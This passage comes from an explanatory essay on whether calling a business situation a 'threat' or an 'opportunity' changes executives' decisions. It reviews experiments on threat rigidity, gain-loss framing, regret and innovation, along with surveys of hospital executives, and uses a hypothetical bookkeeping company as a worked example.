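| Leader's openness to participation | Lower | 0.76 |
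| Deliberation by e-mail | Less | 1.05 |
| Coordination | Less | 0.90 |
| Forwarding messages a colleague had missed | Less | 0.71 |
| Errors in the evacuation plan | More | 2.06 |

All eight results were in the direction Kamphuis predicted, but some are fragile because there were only 26 teams. The reported significance levels match one-sided tests, and the three smallest effects would miss the usual 5 percent threshold in a two-sided test. The increase in errors would easily remain significant. The teams' narrower attention and tighter control therefore came with worse plans, on a task for which they had no standard solution.

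In a second experiment, with 58 teams of officer cadets, Kamphuis gave some teams a short training in who on the team knew what and how to combine their knowledge. Threat damaged coordination, monitoring of one another's performance and awareness of who knew what, but only in teams without the training. This supports Sutcliffe and Vogus, who had objected that researchers too readily treat narrowing and centralization as inevitable. They argued that a group that believes it can act will see more of its situation and become less rigid. Plotnick, Turoff and Van Den Eede (2009), in *Reexamining threat rigidity*, likewise recommend borrowing from crew resource management, which trains flight crews to communicate and share information.

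Laycock's results fit the thesis less well. Laycock suspected that earlier findings were mixed partly because experimenters had used threats unrelated to the decision. In Kamphuis's experiment, for example, the air in the room had no bearing on the evacuation, so distraction may have caused some of the teams' errors. Laycock built a virtual world in which the threat was directly linked to participants' choices. Participants still performed worse under threat and took longer to improve, but they were less likely to persist with a given choice and responded more strongly to short-term rewards.

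In a further study, participants had to learn which option paid best while the payoffs shifted. Laycock fitted a model in which each result moves a person's expectation by a fraction of the surprise:

new expectation = old expectation + learning rate × (result − old expectation)

For instance, someone who expects 50 points and receives 100 will expect 60 next time if the learning rate is 0.2, but 75 if it is 0.5. Threat raised the learning rate and made people more consistent in picking whatever currently looked best. Someone who revises beliefs quickly and always acts on them will change course often, so this consistency need not mean rigidity. Laycock concluded that the results went against threat rigidity.

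An executive's situation resembles Laycock's design in that the threat is part of the problem to be solved. If Laycock's results carry over, a worried committee might react to each month's cancellation figure, cutting the price in March and restoring it in April. They may not carry over, because Laycock studied individuals in a virtual task, while Kamphuis studied teams with a leader and members who could withhold information from one another.

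### Whether the word "threat" is enough

Kamphuis's first experiment shows that people can react to a danger that does not exist. The participants never ran short of oxygen, but a warning in a suitable setting was enough to make them react. This does not necessarily mean that a drafter could get the same reaction by writing "threat" at the top of a paper.

But the warning gave participants what they took to be facts about what might happen to their own bodies, which a label alone does not do. The equivalent in a briefing paper would be a false report that the rival had already taken half of the company's customers. In the terms used earlier, Kamphuis measured something closer to an event effect, although the participants only believed in the event. The word "threat" in the bookkeeping paper doesn't report any such event, and the figures next to it limit how alarmed a careful reader will be.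 The 80 additional cancellations cost the company $4,000 a month, or 0.8 percent of the $500,000 that its 10,000 customers had been paying. An executive can accept that the launch is a threat in the 1987 sense without thinking that the company's vital interests are in danger.

The label could have more effect if the paper left out those figures or the approver did not read that far. An approver who trusts the drafter might then assume that the danger is serious. Even so, the label would have to change what the approver believes about the company's prospects before the mechanism proposed in 1981 could begin.

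The interests at stake may also be those of the executive who approved the $50 price. Turner and colleagues found that threatening only people's self-esteem led to poor decisions, and Laycock counts possible loss of reputation as a form of threat. In Laycock's studies of military personnel and civilians, people who worried about being judged negatively were less motivated to engage with complexity. The executive may therefore feel more threatened by the paper than the company's accounts justify, while a colleague who opposed the price may not feel threatened at all.

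How people interpret a situation also seems to matter. *Why a threat state during a task conflict may be detrimental* reports three studies of disagreement in groups. Members who experienced the disagreement as a threat held more rigidly to their initial views and processed information with more bias than members who experienced it as a challenge. A label might help produce either state, but a "threat" label would have to make readers feel threatened, not just agree that the word fits.

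On the 1981 account, a drafter may influence executives more by how they explain the loss of customers than by whether they call the launch a threat. Executives who read that customers left because a rival undercut the company can unite against that rival, while executives who read that customers left because the company never offered a cheaper version can blame someone on the committee. Both explanations could be true of the same 80 customers, and the drafter could call the launch a threat with either one.

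## Experiments that separate the label from gains and losses

The threat-rigidity thesis predicts that people under threat fall back on what they know, while prospect theory predicts that people facing losses become more willing to gamble. These predictions conflict only if being under threat is the same as facing a loss. In 1996 the psychologist Scott Highhouse published experiments, with different co-authors, that treated threat and loss as separate.

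### Threat and loss as separate manipulations

The best-known demonstration of gain-loss framing shows that a problem can be described in terms of gains or losses without changing whether it is labeled a threat or an opportunity. In 1981, Tversky and Kahneman asked students to choose between two programs for fighting a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One program would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Of the students who read this version, 72 percent chose the sure program. Other students read that 400 people would die under the first program. Under the second, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that 600 would. The outcomes were identical to those in the first version, but 78 percent of these students took the gamble.

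The disease is a threat in both versions of Tversky and Kahneman's problem. They changed only how they described the results of the programs, so their experiment cannot show what people would do if someone called the situation an opportunity.

The bookkeeping company can illustrate all the combinations. Suppose it has a target of $600,000 in additional revenue this year and will get none of it by doing nothing. Plan A, an advertising campaign, would bring in $300,000 for certain. Plan B, the cheaper version of the software, has an even chance of bringing in $600,000 or nothing. The drafter can call the launch a threat or an opportunity, and can measure the results up from zero or down from the target:

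| | Results worded as gains | Results worded as losses |
|---|---|---|
| Launch called a threat | The launch is a threat. Plan A adds $300,000. Plan B has an even chance of adding $600,000 or nothing. | The launch is a threat. Plan A leaves us $300,000 short. Plan B has an even chance of leaving us $600,000 short or on target. |
| Launch called an opportunity | The launch is an opportunity. Plan A adds $300,000. Plan B has an even chance of adding $600,000 or nothing. | The launch is an opportunity. Plan A leaves us $300,000 short. Plan B has an even chance of leaving us $600,000 short or on target. |

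Each plan has the same results in all four cells. The columns differ in gain-loss framing, and the rows differ only in the label.

An experimenter who compares opposite corners of this table can get the label effect backwards. Suppose that, when the paper uses the word "opportunity", 40 percent of executives choose Plan B after reading about gains and 65 percent after reading about losses, and that the word "threat" lowers both figures by 15 points. The threat label then makes executives more cautious, but the loss wording raises the share choosing Plan B by 25 points. An experimenter who compares "opportunity" and gains with "threat" and losses will therefore find 40 percent against 50 percent, and may report that the threat label makes executives bolder.

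Highhouse and Paese's (1996) *Problem Domain and Prospect Frame* avoided this problem by crossing problem domain (threat or opportunity) with prospect frame (gain or loss). Later writers on framing cite the study among those showing that the gain-loss effect is larger and more reliable under some conditions than others. A drafter therefore cannot assume that loss wording will have the same effect under either label. In the example, loss wording might add 25 points under the threat label and only five under the opportunity label, so the average of 15 would be inaccurate for both.

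Such a design comes closer to measuring a label effect when the experimenter changes only the word, as in the table above, than when the experimenter also rewrites the background so that the company is failing in one version and thriving in the other.

Lawsuits offer another way to separate a person's situation from the wording of the outcomes. Most people would see a defendant's position as threatening, while a plaintiff stands to win something. Gilliland and Dunn (2008), in *Decision making in civil disputes*, gave participants four scenarios that combined each of these roles with a positive or a negative frame. Participants who received the positive frame were more willing to settle, whichever side they were on. This fits prospect theory, since settling avoids the uncertainty of a trial. It also suggests that being sued does not by itself lead defendants to gamble.

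The table's columns are simplified, because a description can give one half of an outcome or both. "200 people will be saved" leaves out the 400 who will not be, and the usual loss version leaves out the 200 who will. *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions* tested how much this matters, using an online sample of 906 people and a student sample of 521. Nine descriptions of the options as gains and nine as losses made 81 possible pairs. The usual pattern can grow, disappear or reverse depending on whether the descriptions contain positive information, negative information or both. Prospect theory does not predict this variation, although a considerable framing effect remained in the balanced design.

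An approver could therefore ask to see both the gain and the shortfall, for example that Plan A adds $300,000 and leaves the company $300,000 short of its target. This would probably reduce the influence of the gain-loss wording without removing it, but it would not change the word "threat" or "opportunity" at the top of the paper.

### Labeling the situation or the risky option

The word "threat" can describe the situation, as in "the launch is a threat", or one of the possible responses, as in "Plan B is a threat". Highhouse and Yüce (1996), in *Perspectives, Perceptions, and Risk-Taking Behavior*, found that this difference matters. In their first experiment, with 244 participants, most people saw the risky option as an opportunity when they faced losses and as a threat when they faced gains.

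The choices in Israeli pounds described earlier make this easier to understand. Someone facing a sure loss of 500 is in a bad position, but the gamble is the only way to avoid losing anything. Someone who can have a sure gain of 500 is in a good position, and the gamble puts that 500 at risk. The words that fit the situation and the gamble are therefore opposites:

| | Facing a loss | Facing a gain |
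|---|---|---|
| Word that fits the situation | Threat | Opportunity |
| Word that fits the risky option | Opportunity | Threat |
| Choice prospect theory leads us to expect | The gamble | The sure result |

Highhouse and Yüce's finding concerns the middle row. The top row follows from the usual definitions, if we set aside the question of control.

Before comparing studies that appear to disagree about threats and risk, we need to know what the participants were calling a threat. Suppose one researcher asks people whether they see their situation as a threat or an opportunity, and another asks the same question about the gamble. The first may report that people take more risk when they see a threat, and the second that they take more risk when they see an opportunity, yet both could be describing the same people making the same choices.

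The first experiment does not show that seeing the gamble as an opportunity causes people to take it, because someone who already prefers the gamble might justify that preference by calling it an opportunity. Testing for causation requires the experimenter to assign the label, so Highhouse and Yüce relabeled the same problems in their second experiment.

*Patently Risky*, a study related to patent law by Hoffman, Schwartz and colleagues, tested whether people are more willing to take a risk when it is described favorably, as part of innovation. Participants were significantly less risk-averse when the choice was framed this way. The effect appeared in all three settings, which included experiments with university students and with online workers.

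*Patently Risky* reports that the effect also appeared with both positive and negative payoffs. Gain-loss framing would not produce this pattern, because it makes people more cautious about gains and less cautious about losses. A favorable description of the risky option seems to have its own influence. However, Hoffman and colleagues did not test the word "opportunity", and a frame based on investing or innovating may also remind people that society admires those who take such risks.

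To express the size of the effect, Hoffman and colleagues converted it into a fall in the coefficient of relative risk aversion, a standard measure of how much people dislike risk. In the usual model, the value of a positive sum of money x depends on this coefficient, r:

value of x = x^(1 − r) / (1 − r), where r is not 1

When r is 0, people care only about the average result. When r is above 0, they accept a lower average in exchange for certainty. For r between 0 and 1, an even chance of winning $100 or nothing is worth as much to them as this sure amount:

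sure amount = $100 × 0.5^(1 / (1 − r))

For example, a person with an r of 0.5 would value the gamble at $25. If a favorable frame lowered r to 0.25, the same person would value it at about $40, even though the payoffs and odds had not changed. Both values of r are invented for illustration.

Even a change of this size may not affect a decision. An executive who judged Plan B in the same way would value it at $150,000 before the change and about $238,000 after it. Both figures are below the $300,000 that Plan A brings in for certain, so the executive would still choose Plan A. If Plan A brought in only $200,000, the executive would switch to Plan B after the same change. A favorable label is most likely to matter when the options are already close in value.

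### How other issues change the reading

People can also come to see an issue differently without anyone relabeling it. Highhouse, Paese and Leatherberry (1996), in *Contrast Effects on Strategic-Issue Framing*, tested whether what people have just read affects how they interpret an ambiguous issue. In the first experiment, 176 participants read about either several clear business threats or several clear opportunities, and then described an ambiguous strategic issue. Those who had read about opportunities described it as a threat, while those who had read about threats did not see it as threatening.

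A second experiment, with 185 participants, produced the same contrast with only one preceding scenario. It also varied whether participants saw the scenario and the issue together or one after the other. In a third experiment, with 72 participants, the contrast appeared in participants' intentions and actions as well as their perceptions.

The third experiment helps answer a question Gooding left open: whether managers' readings of an issue cause their recommendations. Highhouse and colleagues changed the scenarios surrounding the issue, and both the readings and the responses changed. This is better evidence that a reading can influence action, though it comes from a small group. The scenarios might also have affected responses in another way, such as by changing people's mood.

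A drafter may therefore have less control over how a committee reads an issue than it seems from a single paper. If the bookkeeping company's committee hears about a large new contract just before it discusses the rival's launch, the launch may look more threatening than it would after news of a lawsuit, whatever the drafter has called it. Whoever sets the agenda could influence the committee without changing the paper. If the contrast also applies to labels, a drafter who calls every issue a threat may make each new one seem less alarming, but the experiments used clear threats, not ambiguous issues labelled as threats.

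### Managerial problems and working managers

*Risk perception and risky choice* (Xie and Wang, 2003) used managerial scenarios and found that gains and positive wording raised risk-taking, which prospect theory does not predict. If executives generally respond this way, someone drafting a proposal who wants the committee to choose the riskier of two plans should describe the revenue that plan could add rather than the shortfall it could prevent.

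One possible explanation is that positive wording makes the risky option itself look better. In business, the risky option is often a new venture, so describing the situation positively may also make the venture more attractive, much as the innovation frame did in *Patently Risky*. If so, a comparison with experiments that describe only the outcomes as gains or losses would be misleading.

Positive wording may also make success seem more likely. Readers have little reason to revise exact odds, but a business scenario often leaves them room to judge the odds themselves. In Gilliland and Dunn's second experiment, people's willingness to settle depended on how likely they thought they were to win as well as on the frame. If an optimistic paper leads an executive to put Plan B's chance of success at 60 percent instead of 50, its average result rises from $300,000 to $360,000. An executive who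 is neutral about risk would then prefer it to Plan A because it seems more likely to succeed, without having become more willing to take risks.

Gooding gives an example of how a frame can change expectations in this way. Managers who assume a rival's promotion will take their sales may cut their prices and earn less on each sale. Managers who assume it will increase demand across the industry may suggest a joint promotion, which could raise sales and reduce costs. The two groups expect different results from the same promotion, so we can learn little about their attitudes to risk from their choices.

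Managerial subject matter alone does not seem to reverse the gain-loss effect. In 2025, Mayiwar, in *(Almost) No Evidence of Self–Other Differences in Risk Preferences and Cognitive Processing*, reported four experiments with 1,337 people in Norway, using problems adapted to their work or to working life in general:

| Participants | Number | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Financial advisors at a trade union | 271 | Investing a pension |
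| Mostly leaders at a municipality | 237 | Layoffs |
| Mostly leaders at a hospital | 239 | Layoffs |
| Employees and leaders from various organizations | 590 | Negotiating a salary |

Each participant chose between a safe and a risky option in both a gain version and a loss version, in random order, and rated the strength of the preference from 1 to 9. In all four experiments, people preferred the risky option more in the loss version. The order of the versions did not change the results.

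These problems stated the odds, unlike those in many business papers. This fits the idea that positive wording encourages risk partly by changing what people expect to happen. The comparison with Xie and Wang's experiments is only suggestive, because the experiments also differ in other ways, including date and participants.

Mayiwar provides good evidence that gain-loss framing affects working leaders, but does not test the words "threat" and "opportunity". Like the disease problem, the layoff problems present bad news whether the outcomes are given as jobs saved or jobs lost. They therefore compare the two columns within the "threat" row of the first table, and cannot show what would happen if a drafter changed the label.

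Executives usually decide on behalf of other people, so results from people deciding for themselves might not apply to them. In Mayiwar's experiments, about half the participants decided for themselves, and the others decided for a client or a colleague. Deciding for someone else did not consistently change how much risk participants took or how strongly the frame affected them, although a decision about a colleague's salary is very different from one about a company's strategy.

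Executives also have to justify their decisions, and Mayiwar notes that people who expect to do so often resist common biases better. But other people's expectations could make executives more sensitive to framing. Mayiwar cites a 2022 study by Dorison and Heller, which found that people place more trust in decision-makers who are sensitive to framing and consider them better leaders. An executive who ignores a frame may therefore be more consistent but be trusted less and seem a worse leader.

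All the choices in Mayiwar's experiments were hypothetical, so no real jobs or pensions were at stake. Mayiwar cites a 2019 meta-analysis of decisions made for oneself and for others, which found no difference between real and hypothetical decisions. This gives some reassurance about simple risky choices, but less about decisions by a committee that has months to discuss a problem, can ask for more evidence and must live with the result.

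The evidence for labels is also thinner than the evidence for gain-loss framing. Researchers have repeatedly found that people take more risk to avoid losses than to make gains, although the majority does not always switch from the safe option to the gamble. The most direct experiments on threats and opportunities date from 1996 and 2003, before psychologists commonly registered their hypotheses and analyses in advance, as Mayiwar did. A new test could give executives the four papers from the first table, with the odds stated, and measure how often they choose Plan B.

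Even a clear result from that test would be hard to apply to many business decisions, because executives may disagree about which option is riskier. At the bookkeeping company, one executive may think the cheaper version is riskier, since nobody knows how well it will sell. Another may think keeping the $50 price is riskier, since customers are leaving. If a label made both more cautious, the first would oppose the cheaper version and the second would support it.

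## Two experiments on innovating under threat and opportunity

Whether a label makes an executive bolder depends partly on which option the executive thinks is riskier. In *Market disruption, innovation, and uncertainty*, Zürn, Buder and Unfried (2024) asked people to make that judgment before deciding whether a company should innovate. The researchers, from the non-profit Nuremberg Institute for Market Decisions (NIM), wanted to explain why companies facing a threat often stick with their existing business, when prospect theory implies that expected losses should make them more willing to take risks.

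### Six companies with good or bad news

Zürn and colleagues wrote six business scenarios, each set in a different industry. Each scenario described a company, an event and an innovation the company could adopt in response. The event was a change in legislation, demand or competition. It had two versions, one that threatened the company and one that offered it an opportunity.

Every participant read all six scenarios in random order, with three randomly chosen scenarios in the threat version and the other three in the opportunity version. An unusually attractive innovation therefore did not systematically favor either version.

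For the first experiment, the researchers recruited 150 US nationals through Prolific, an online platform for research volunteers. For each scenario, participants said whether innovating or not innovating had the more uncertain outcome, then chose whether to innovate. The second experiment used the same scenarios with 150 new people, one of whom the researchers excluded for misunderstanding the task. Before choosing, these participants rated from 1 to 6 how much pride they would feel if they innovated and succeeded, and how much regret if they innovated and failed.

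| | Asked about uncertainty first | Asked about pride and regret first |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to innovate, opportunity version | 72% | 77% |
| Chose to innovate, threat version | 65% | 58% |
| Difference | 7 points | 19 points |
| Effect size (dz) | 0.18 | 0.46 |

People innovated less often under threat in both experiments, although even then they chose to innovate more often than not.

The effect size dz shows how large the average difference is compared with how much that difference varies from person to person. To calculate it, one takes the percentage of opportunities in which each participant innovated and subtracts the percentage of threats in which the same participant did so. Someone who innovated in all three opportunities and two of the three threats would score 33 points. Then dz is the average of these scores divided by their standard deviation. It can also be calculated from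 the t statistic of the significance test and the number of participants, n:

dz = t / √n

The effect size dz is 2.24 / √150 = 0.18 for the first experiment and 5.62 / √149 = 0.46 for the second. A dz of 0.18 with an average difference of 7 percentage points implies a standard deviation of about 38 points, so many participants must have shown no difference or the opposite one. On average, participants in the first experiment innovated in 2.16 of their three opportunities and 1.95 of their three threats, a gap of about a fifth of a decision. In the second, the gap was more than half a decision. The dz values are not directly comparable with the effect sizes from Kamphuis's experiment, which compared separate groups of teams.

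The first result would be weak evidence on its own. The researchers chose a sample large enough to give them an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect size (dz) of 0.23, but that chance would fall to about 60 percent if the true effect were 0.18. The second experiment is much stronger evidence that the threat versions reduced innovation.

### Does innovation look less risky under threat?

Zürn and colleagues proposed that threats change which option seems risky. In their model, a company that does not innovate gets only the consequences of the event, E. A company that innovates also gets the consequences of the innovation, I, and pays a known cost, c:

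outcome without innovation = E

outcome with innovation = E + I − c

E is positive on average for an opportunity and negative for a threat, while I is positive on average in both cases. Both are uncertain. If they are also independent of each other, their variances (a measure of uncertainty) add up, and the innovation's share of the total is:

share = Var(I) / (Var(E) + Var(I))

The model assumes that Var(E) is larger for threats because people feel less in control of them. Suppose Var(I) is 100 in both cases, while Var(E) is 100 for an opportunity and 300 for a threat. The innovation then accounts for half of the total uncertainty under the opportunity but only a quarter under the threat, because the company already faces more uncertainty under the threat.

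As predicted, participants judged innovation to be the more uncertain option more often for opportunities (74 percent) than for threats (66 percent; dz = 0.20). Zürn and colleagues concluded that this difference could reconcile prospect theory with threat-rigidity. If innovation looks less risky under threat, someone who wants to take a risk has less reason to innovate.

However, the shift is too small to explain the result. Suppose all participants had followed a simple version of prospect theory, choosing the option they thought more uncertain under threat and the one they thought less uncertain under opportunity. They would have innovated in 66 percent of threats and 26 percent of opportunities. In fact, they innovated in 65 percent of threats and 72 percent of opportunities. A change in perceived risk might weaken the push to innovate under threat, but something else must have made innovation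 less common under threat than under opportunity.

The model leads to the same conclusion. If E and I are independent, E + I − c has a higher variance than E alone, so innovating is the riskier choice however uncertain the threat is.

It is also doubtful that low control implies high uncertainty. A new tax may impose a loss that a company can predict to the dollar but cannot prevent. Zürn and colleagues asked about perceived uncertainty and control in the second experiment but do not report the answers, so their assumption about Var(E) remains untested.

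### How much regret explains

Their other explanation is that people avoid innovating because they expect to regret it if it fails. A manager who replaces an old product and fails can easily imagine having kept it, but one who keeps it while its sales fall has more trouble imagining the success of a product that never existed. Zürn and colleagues expected threats to widen this gap, because losses weigh more heavily than gains.

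Participants expected to feel more regret over a failed innovation under threat (dz = 0.25). The pride they expected to feel after a success did not differ significantly.

The researchers also suggested that asking about regret made participants think about it more, which would explain why threats reduced innovation more in the second experiment. The reduction grew from 7 to 19 points, an increase of about 2.6 times its standard error (calculated from the reported tests), so it is probably not due to chance. But the second experiment also dropped the question about uncertainty and added one about pride. Innovation under opportunity rose from 72 to 77 percent, although thinking about regret should, if anything, have lowered it. The question about pride may have encouraged people to innovate when the news was good.

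A mediation analysis tests the regret account more directly. It measures how much the effect of threats shrinks when expected regret is held constant. If regret explained most of the effect, the coefficient for threat should move close to zero. It moved only from −0.926 to −0.901, a reduction of less than 3 percent.

These coefficients are easiest to understand as changes in the log odds of innovating, the usual scale for yes-or-no choices. Read this way, a threat multiplies the odds of innovating by 0.40 before adjusting for regret and by 0.41 after. Since 77 percent innovated under opportunity, about 57.0 percent would innovate under threat without the adjustment and 57.6 percent with it.

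Multiplying the effect of threats on regret (0.231) by the relationship between regret and innovation (−0.345) gives another estimate of regret's role, −0.080, or about 9 percent of the total effect. The two methods need not agree exactly when the outcome is a yes-or-no choice, but both leave more than nine-tenths of the effect unexplained. Zürn and colleagues tentatively describe regret as a partial explanation and acknowledge that their method cannot show that it causes people to reject innovation. Someone who already dislikes a proposal may expect to regret adopting it.

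They also asked only about regret after a failed innovation, although their explanation depends on how that regret compares with the regret of having done nothing. Doing nothing can bring more regret. Zürn and colleagues cite *The Inaction Effect in the Psychology of Regret* (Zeelenberg, van den Bos and colleagues, 2002) in support of their account. In its experiments, Dutch students considered two soccer coaches whose teams had just lost. One coach fielded three new players in the next match and the other changed nothing, but both teams lost again. Across three experiments, 69 percent of students thought the coach who had changed nothing would feel more regret. When the students knew nothing about an earlier match, 78 percent thought the coach who had made changes would feel more.

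Zeelenberg and colleagues also found that the reason for the earlier loss mattered. When amateur teams had lost to professionals, students divided almost evenly over which coach would feel more regret, presumably because the defeat gave neither coach much reason to change the team. A threat differs from a loss that has already happened, but executives facing many threats have already had some losses. At the bookkeeping company, executives who see the 80 extra cancellations as proof that the product needs to change may expect to regret doing nothing. If cancellations had risen by the same proportion across the industry, the executives might have less reason to blame themselves for leaving the product alone.

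### The scenarios changed the facts

The differences of 7 and 19 points are event effects, because the two versions of each scenario described different events. For the bookkeeping company, one paper in a comparable pair might describe a rival's launch of a $30 service, and the other the largest rival's exit from the market. An executive could reasonably decide differently about the cheaper version in each case, even if neither paper contained the word "threat" or "opportunity".

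Zürn and colleagues treat lower innovation under threat as a bias. This seems natural in their model, where the expected benefit of innovation, the average of I minus c, is the same whatever the event. In practice, the benefit often depends on the event. Suppose the cheaper version costs $100,000 to develop. It might bring in $150,000 if a departing rival leaves thousands of customers looking for a new supplier, but only $80,000 if it has to compete with the $30 service. An unbiased executive who cared only about the average result would develop it in the first case and reject it in the second.

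To show a bias, the researchers would need to establish that the innovation was equally worthwhile in both versions. They asked participants in the second experiment to evaluate the innovations, but their reported analyses do not account for those ratings.

They also combined the results from all six scenarios, so it is unclear whether new laws, falling demand and new competitors had similar effects. A large effect in one or two scenarios could account for much of the average. Separate results for the three kinds of event would have been a first step toward the clearer account of threats that DeBode and colleagues ask for.

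Since the facts changed, neither difference tells a drafter how much the word alone would influence an approver.

### Whether managers respond in the same way

The participants came from the general public and made hypothetical choices about innovations that someone else had already developed. Zürn and colleagues expected professionals to be less willing to innovate overall, but saw no reason in advance why threats would affect them differently.

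*How the Past and the Present Shape Decisions for the Future* (Zürn, Buder and Unfried, 2023) describes a study with 400 people from the general population, 400 people with some management experience and 400 US-based top managers from large companies. Participants read that a company's previous innovation had succeeded or failed, then decided whether it should innovate again. In the opportunity condition, not innovating brought a safe, medium-sized gain, while innovating brought either a larger gain or nothing. In the threat condition, the same amounts were losses. The payoffs also affected participants' own earnings.

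Top managers innovated much less under threat than under opportunity, while less experienced participants innovated more. NIM's *How Do Risk Perception and Past Experience Shape Innovation and the Future*, a summary of the project, describes the increase among people without management responsibility as slight. Even a slight increase is the opposite of what Zürn and colleagues found with the general public in the six scenarios.

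The payoffs may explain why. In the 2023 study, people under threat faced a certain loss unless they innovated, and innovating gave them a chance of avoiding it. This closely resembles the gambles in Kahneman and Tversky's experiments. In the six scenarios, a company that did nothing might still escape serious harm, and participants had to judge the chances themselves.

That explanation does not account for the top managers, who tended to accept the certain loss. Their choices also differ from those of the Norwegian leaders in Mayiwar's experiments, who preferred the risky option more when the outcomes were described as losses. Top managers may have particular reasons to distrust innovation. In the 2023 study, they were less willing to innovate if the company's previous attempt had failed.

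Another experiment seems at first to confirm the 2024 result. Aarøen and Selart studied managers in Norwegian firms in *Risk framing and business model adaptation* (2020), the final version of which was published as *Opportunities, Threats, and Strategic Choice* (2025). Managers selected changes that their own firms had experienced, such as new technology or shifting customer preferences. For each change, they read scenarios with possible gains or losses and chose up to six ways of adapting the business, such as changing prices or reorganizing. The 95 managers in the final analysis chose an average of 4.76 adaptations when facing gains and 3.45 when facing losses (dz ≈ 0.62).

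But the payoffs favored change more in some scenarios than in others. In the least risky scenario, the firm would gain 50 units for certain by changing nothing and an average of 80 by adapting, so adapting was 30 units better on average. In the riskiest one, it would lose 50 for certain by changing nothing and an average of 125 by adapting, so adapting was 75 units worse on average. A manager who understood these figures and was indifferent to risk would adapt only in the first scenario. The result is another event effect, and some of it may come from managers correctly comparing the average payoffs.

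Both experiments predate the 2024 paper, so neither is a replication of its six-scenario study. That paper is still a working paper, which its publisher circulated for comment. NIM's list of publications, which has entries up to July 2026, includes no follow-up with managers.

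## Surveys of executives and what their organizations did

In Zürn and colleagues' experiments, people made decisions for fictional companies. Surveys can ask executives about the organizations they run and what those organizations did, but researchers usually can't control who faces a threat and who faces an opportunity.

Thomas and McDaniel (1990), in *Interpreting Strategic Issues*, asked the chief executives of 151 hospitals to interpret the same situation. Their interpretations differed depending on their hospital's strategy and how its top management team handled information. Because all the executives had the same description, it cannot explain why they disagreed.

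*Hospitals as interpretation systems*, a related study of 162 hospitals by Thomas, McDaniel and Anderson, found that a hospital's strategy was related to whether its chief executive saw an issue as controllable. How the hospital processed information was related to that too, but also to whether the executive saw the issue as positive or negative and as a gain or a loss.

Executives at two organizations may disagree about whether an issue is a threat or an opportunity and both be right. For example, a new rule that favors outpatient care could bring money to a hospital that already runs clinics and take it from one that does not.

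### From what executives see to what organizations do

In *Organizational Actions in Response to Threats and Opportunities* (2001), Chattopadhyay, Glick and Huber studied actions as well as interpretations. They compared a model in which threats and opportunities lead directly to different actions with one in which their effects depend on the organization's characteristics. According to *Managerial Reactions to Ambiguous Environmental Changes*, the characteristics that mattered included strategic orientation and slack (spare resources).

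Researchers usually test the second kind of model with an equation like this one:

risk taken = a + b × threat + c × slack + d × (threat × slack)

If d is zero, a threat has the same effect in every company. If b is 0.2 and d is 0.1 (invented figures), one more point of threat adds 0.2 points of risk in a company with no slack and 0.7 points in a company whose slack is 5.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues also separated the two attributes that the word "threat" combines, linking loss of control to the threat-rigidity thesis and likely loss of resources to prospect theory. Threats, but not opportunities, had the effects that earlier work predicted, both directly and in combination with the organization's characteristics.

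One reason may be that the predictions about opportunities had weaker theoretical support. The threat-rigidity thesis does not explicitly cover opportunities, as George and colleagues point out, so researchers have to infer that a sense of control would free managers from routine. The survey may also have missed real effects of opportunities. Two effects can be similar in size even when only one is statistically significant.

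### Threats to resources and threats to control

George, Chattopadhyay and colleagues use the same distinction in their 2006 paper to reconcile the two theories. In the experiments behind prospect theory, people stood to gain or lose money or lives, and they knew the odds. The organizational studies behind the threat-rigidity thesis dealt with chaotic situations in which nobody could predict the results of an action. George and colleagues therefore argue that prospect theory describes threats to resources and threat-rigidity describes threats to control.

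They find some support in interviews that March and Shapira published in 1987. The managers agreed that missing a target justifies taking more risk. But they were also more willing to take risks when they had enough assets to feel sure of keeping control over the company's future. When they lacked control, risk-taking seemed to them more like gambling.

George and colleagues were mainly interested in legitimacy, which is roughly whether regulators, customers and others accept what an organization does as proper. Copying respected organizations is usually the safe course, because an organization that departs from accepted practice may lose support. If threats to resources encourage risk and threats to control discourage it, four predictions follow:

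| What managers expect | Predicted response | A case that George and colleagues cite |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of resources | Depart from accepted practice | The University of Wisconsin, as state funding shrank, began to argue for its budget with written narratives |
| Gain of resources | Conform | Cities adopted civil service reforms that more established cities already had |
| Loss of control | Conform | Pharmacists whose autonomy was in question behaved as their profession approved |
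| Gain of control | Depart from accepted practice | New professional associations in finance laid claim to governing their field |

The paper is theoretical, and its cases illustrate its predictions but don't test them. George and colleagues say that after Eastern Europe's planned economies collapsed, some firms responded to lost resources by forming risky new networks, while others responded to lost control by copying Western companies. Many of these firms had presumably lost both. Unless someone finds out which loss the managers had in mind before they acted, almost any response could count as support for the theory.

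The two predictions about gains need particular caution because the 2001 survey did not find the expected effects of opportunities. Equating conformity with safety is also questionable, because doing what other firms do can be dangerous, for example when every supplier in an industry is cutting prices below cost.

The distinction would matter little if managers who expected a loss of resources always expected a loss of control as well. But the correlations of .50 to .56 between the two leave plenty of room for one without the other. If the answers on both scales follow a bell-shaped distribution, the share of managers who are above average on one scale and below average on the other depends on the correlation, r:

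share = 1/2 − arcsin(r) / π

This comes to 33 percent at .50 and 31 percent at .56. In a group of nine managers, about three would lean one way on resources and the other on control.

### Four ways to read two drafts

The bookkeeping company's threat draft gives the committee two reasons to worry. The company lost revenue from the 80 extra cancellations, and it has limited control over its own market because it cannot change the rival's $30 price.

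Suppose most established suppliers already sell a cheap basic version of their software, and nobody in the industry charges by the invoice. George and colleagues would expect a committee member who takes "threat" to mean lost revenue to be more open to charging by the invoice, and one who takes it to mean lost control to prefer a basic version like everyone else's.

The opportunity draft reverses this. A member who thinks about the revenue from 300 additional enquiries should favor the basic version, because it is the proven way to earn that revenue. Another member may notice that the rival offers no telephone support and conclude that the company can now set the terms of competition. That member should be more willing to try something new, such as selling bookkeeping advice by telephone.

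So each label can lead to either kind of response. Suppose the shares of members who favor the unusual response are as follows (again, the figures are invented):

| | Members thinking about revenue | Members thinking about control |
|---|---|---|
| Paper says "threat" | 70% | 30% |
| Paper says "opportunity" | 30% | 70% |

If half the members think about revenue and half about control, 50 percent will favor the unusual response whichever draft they read. A researcher comparing the two averages would find no label effect, even though the word strongly affected every group. If 80 percent think about revenue, 62 percent will favor the unusual response after reading "threat" and 38 percent after reading "opportunity". If 80 percent think about control, the figures will be 38 percent for "threat" and 62 percent for "opportunity". Studies of the same two words could therefore reach opposite results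 because their materials made people think of different losses.

A drafter could remove the uncertainty by writing "this is a threat to our revenue" or "this is a threat to our control over prices". But either phrase contains more information than the label alone, and the committee can check it against the figures.

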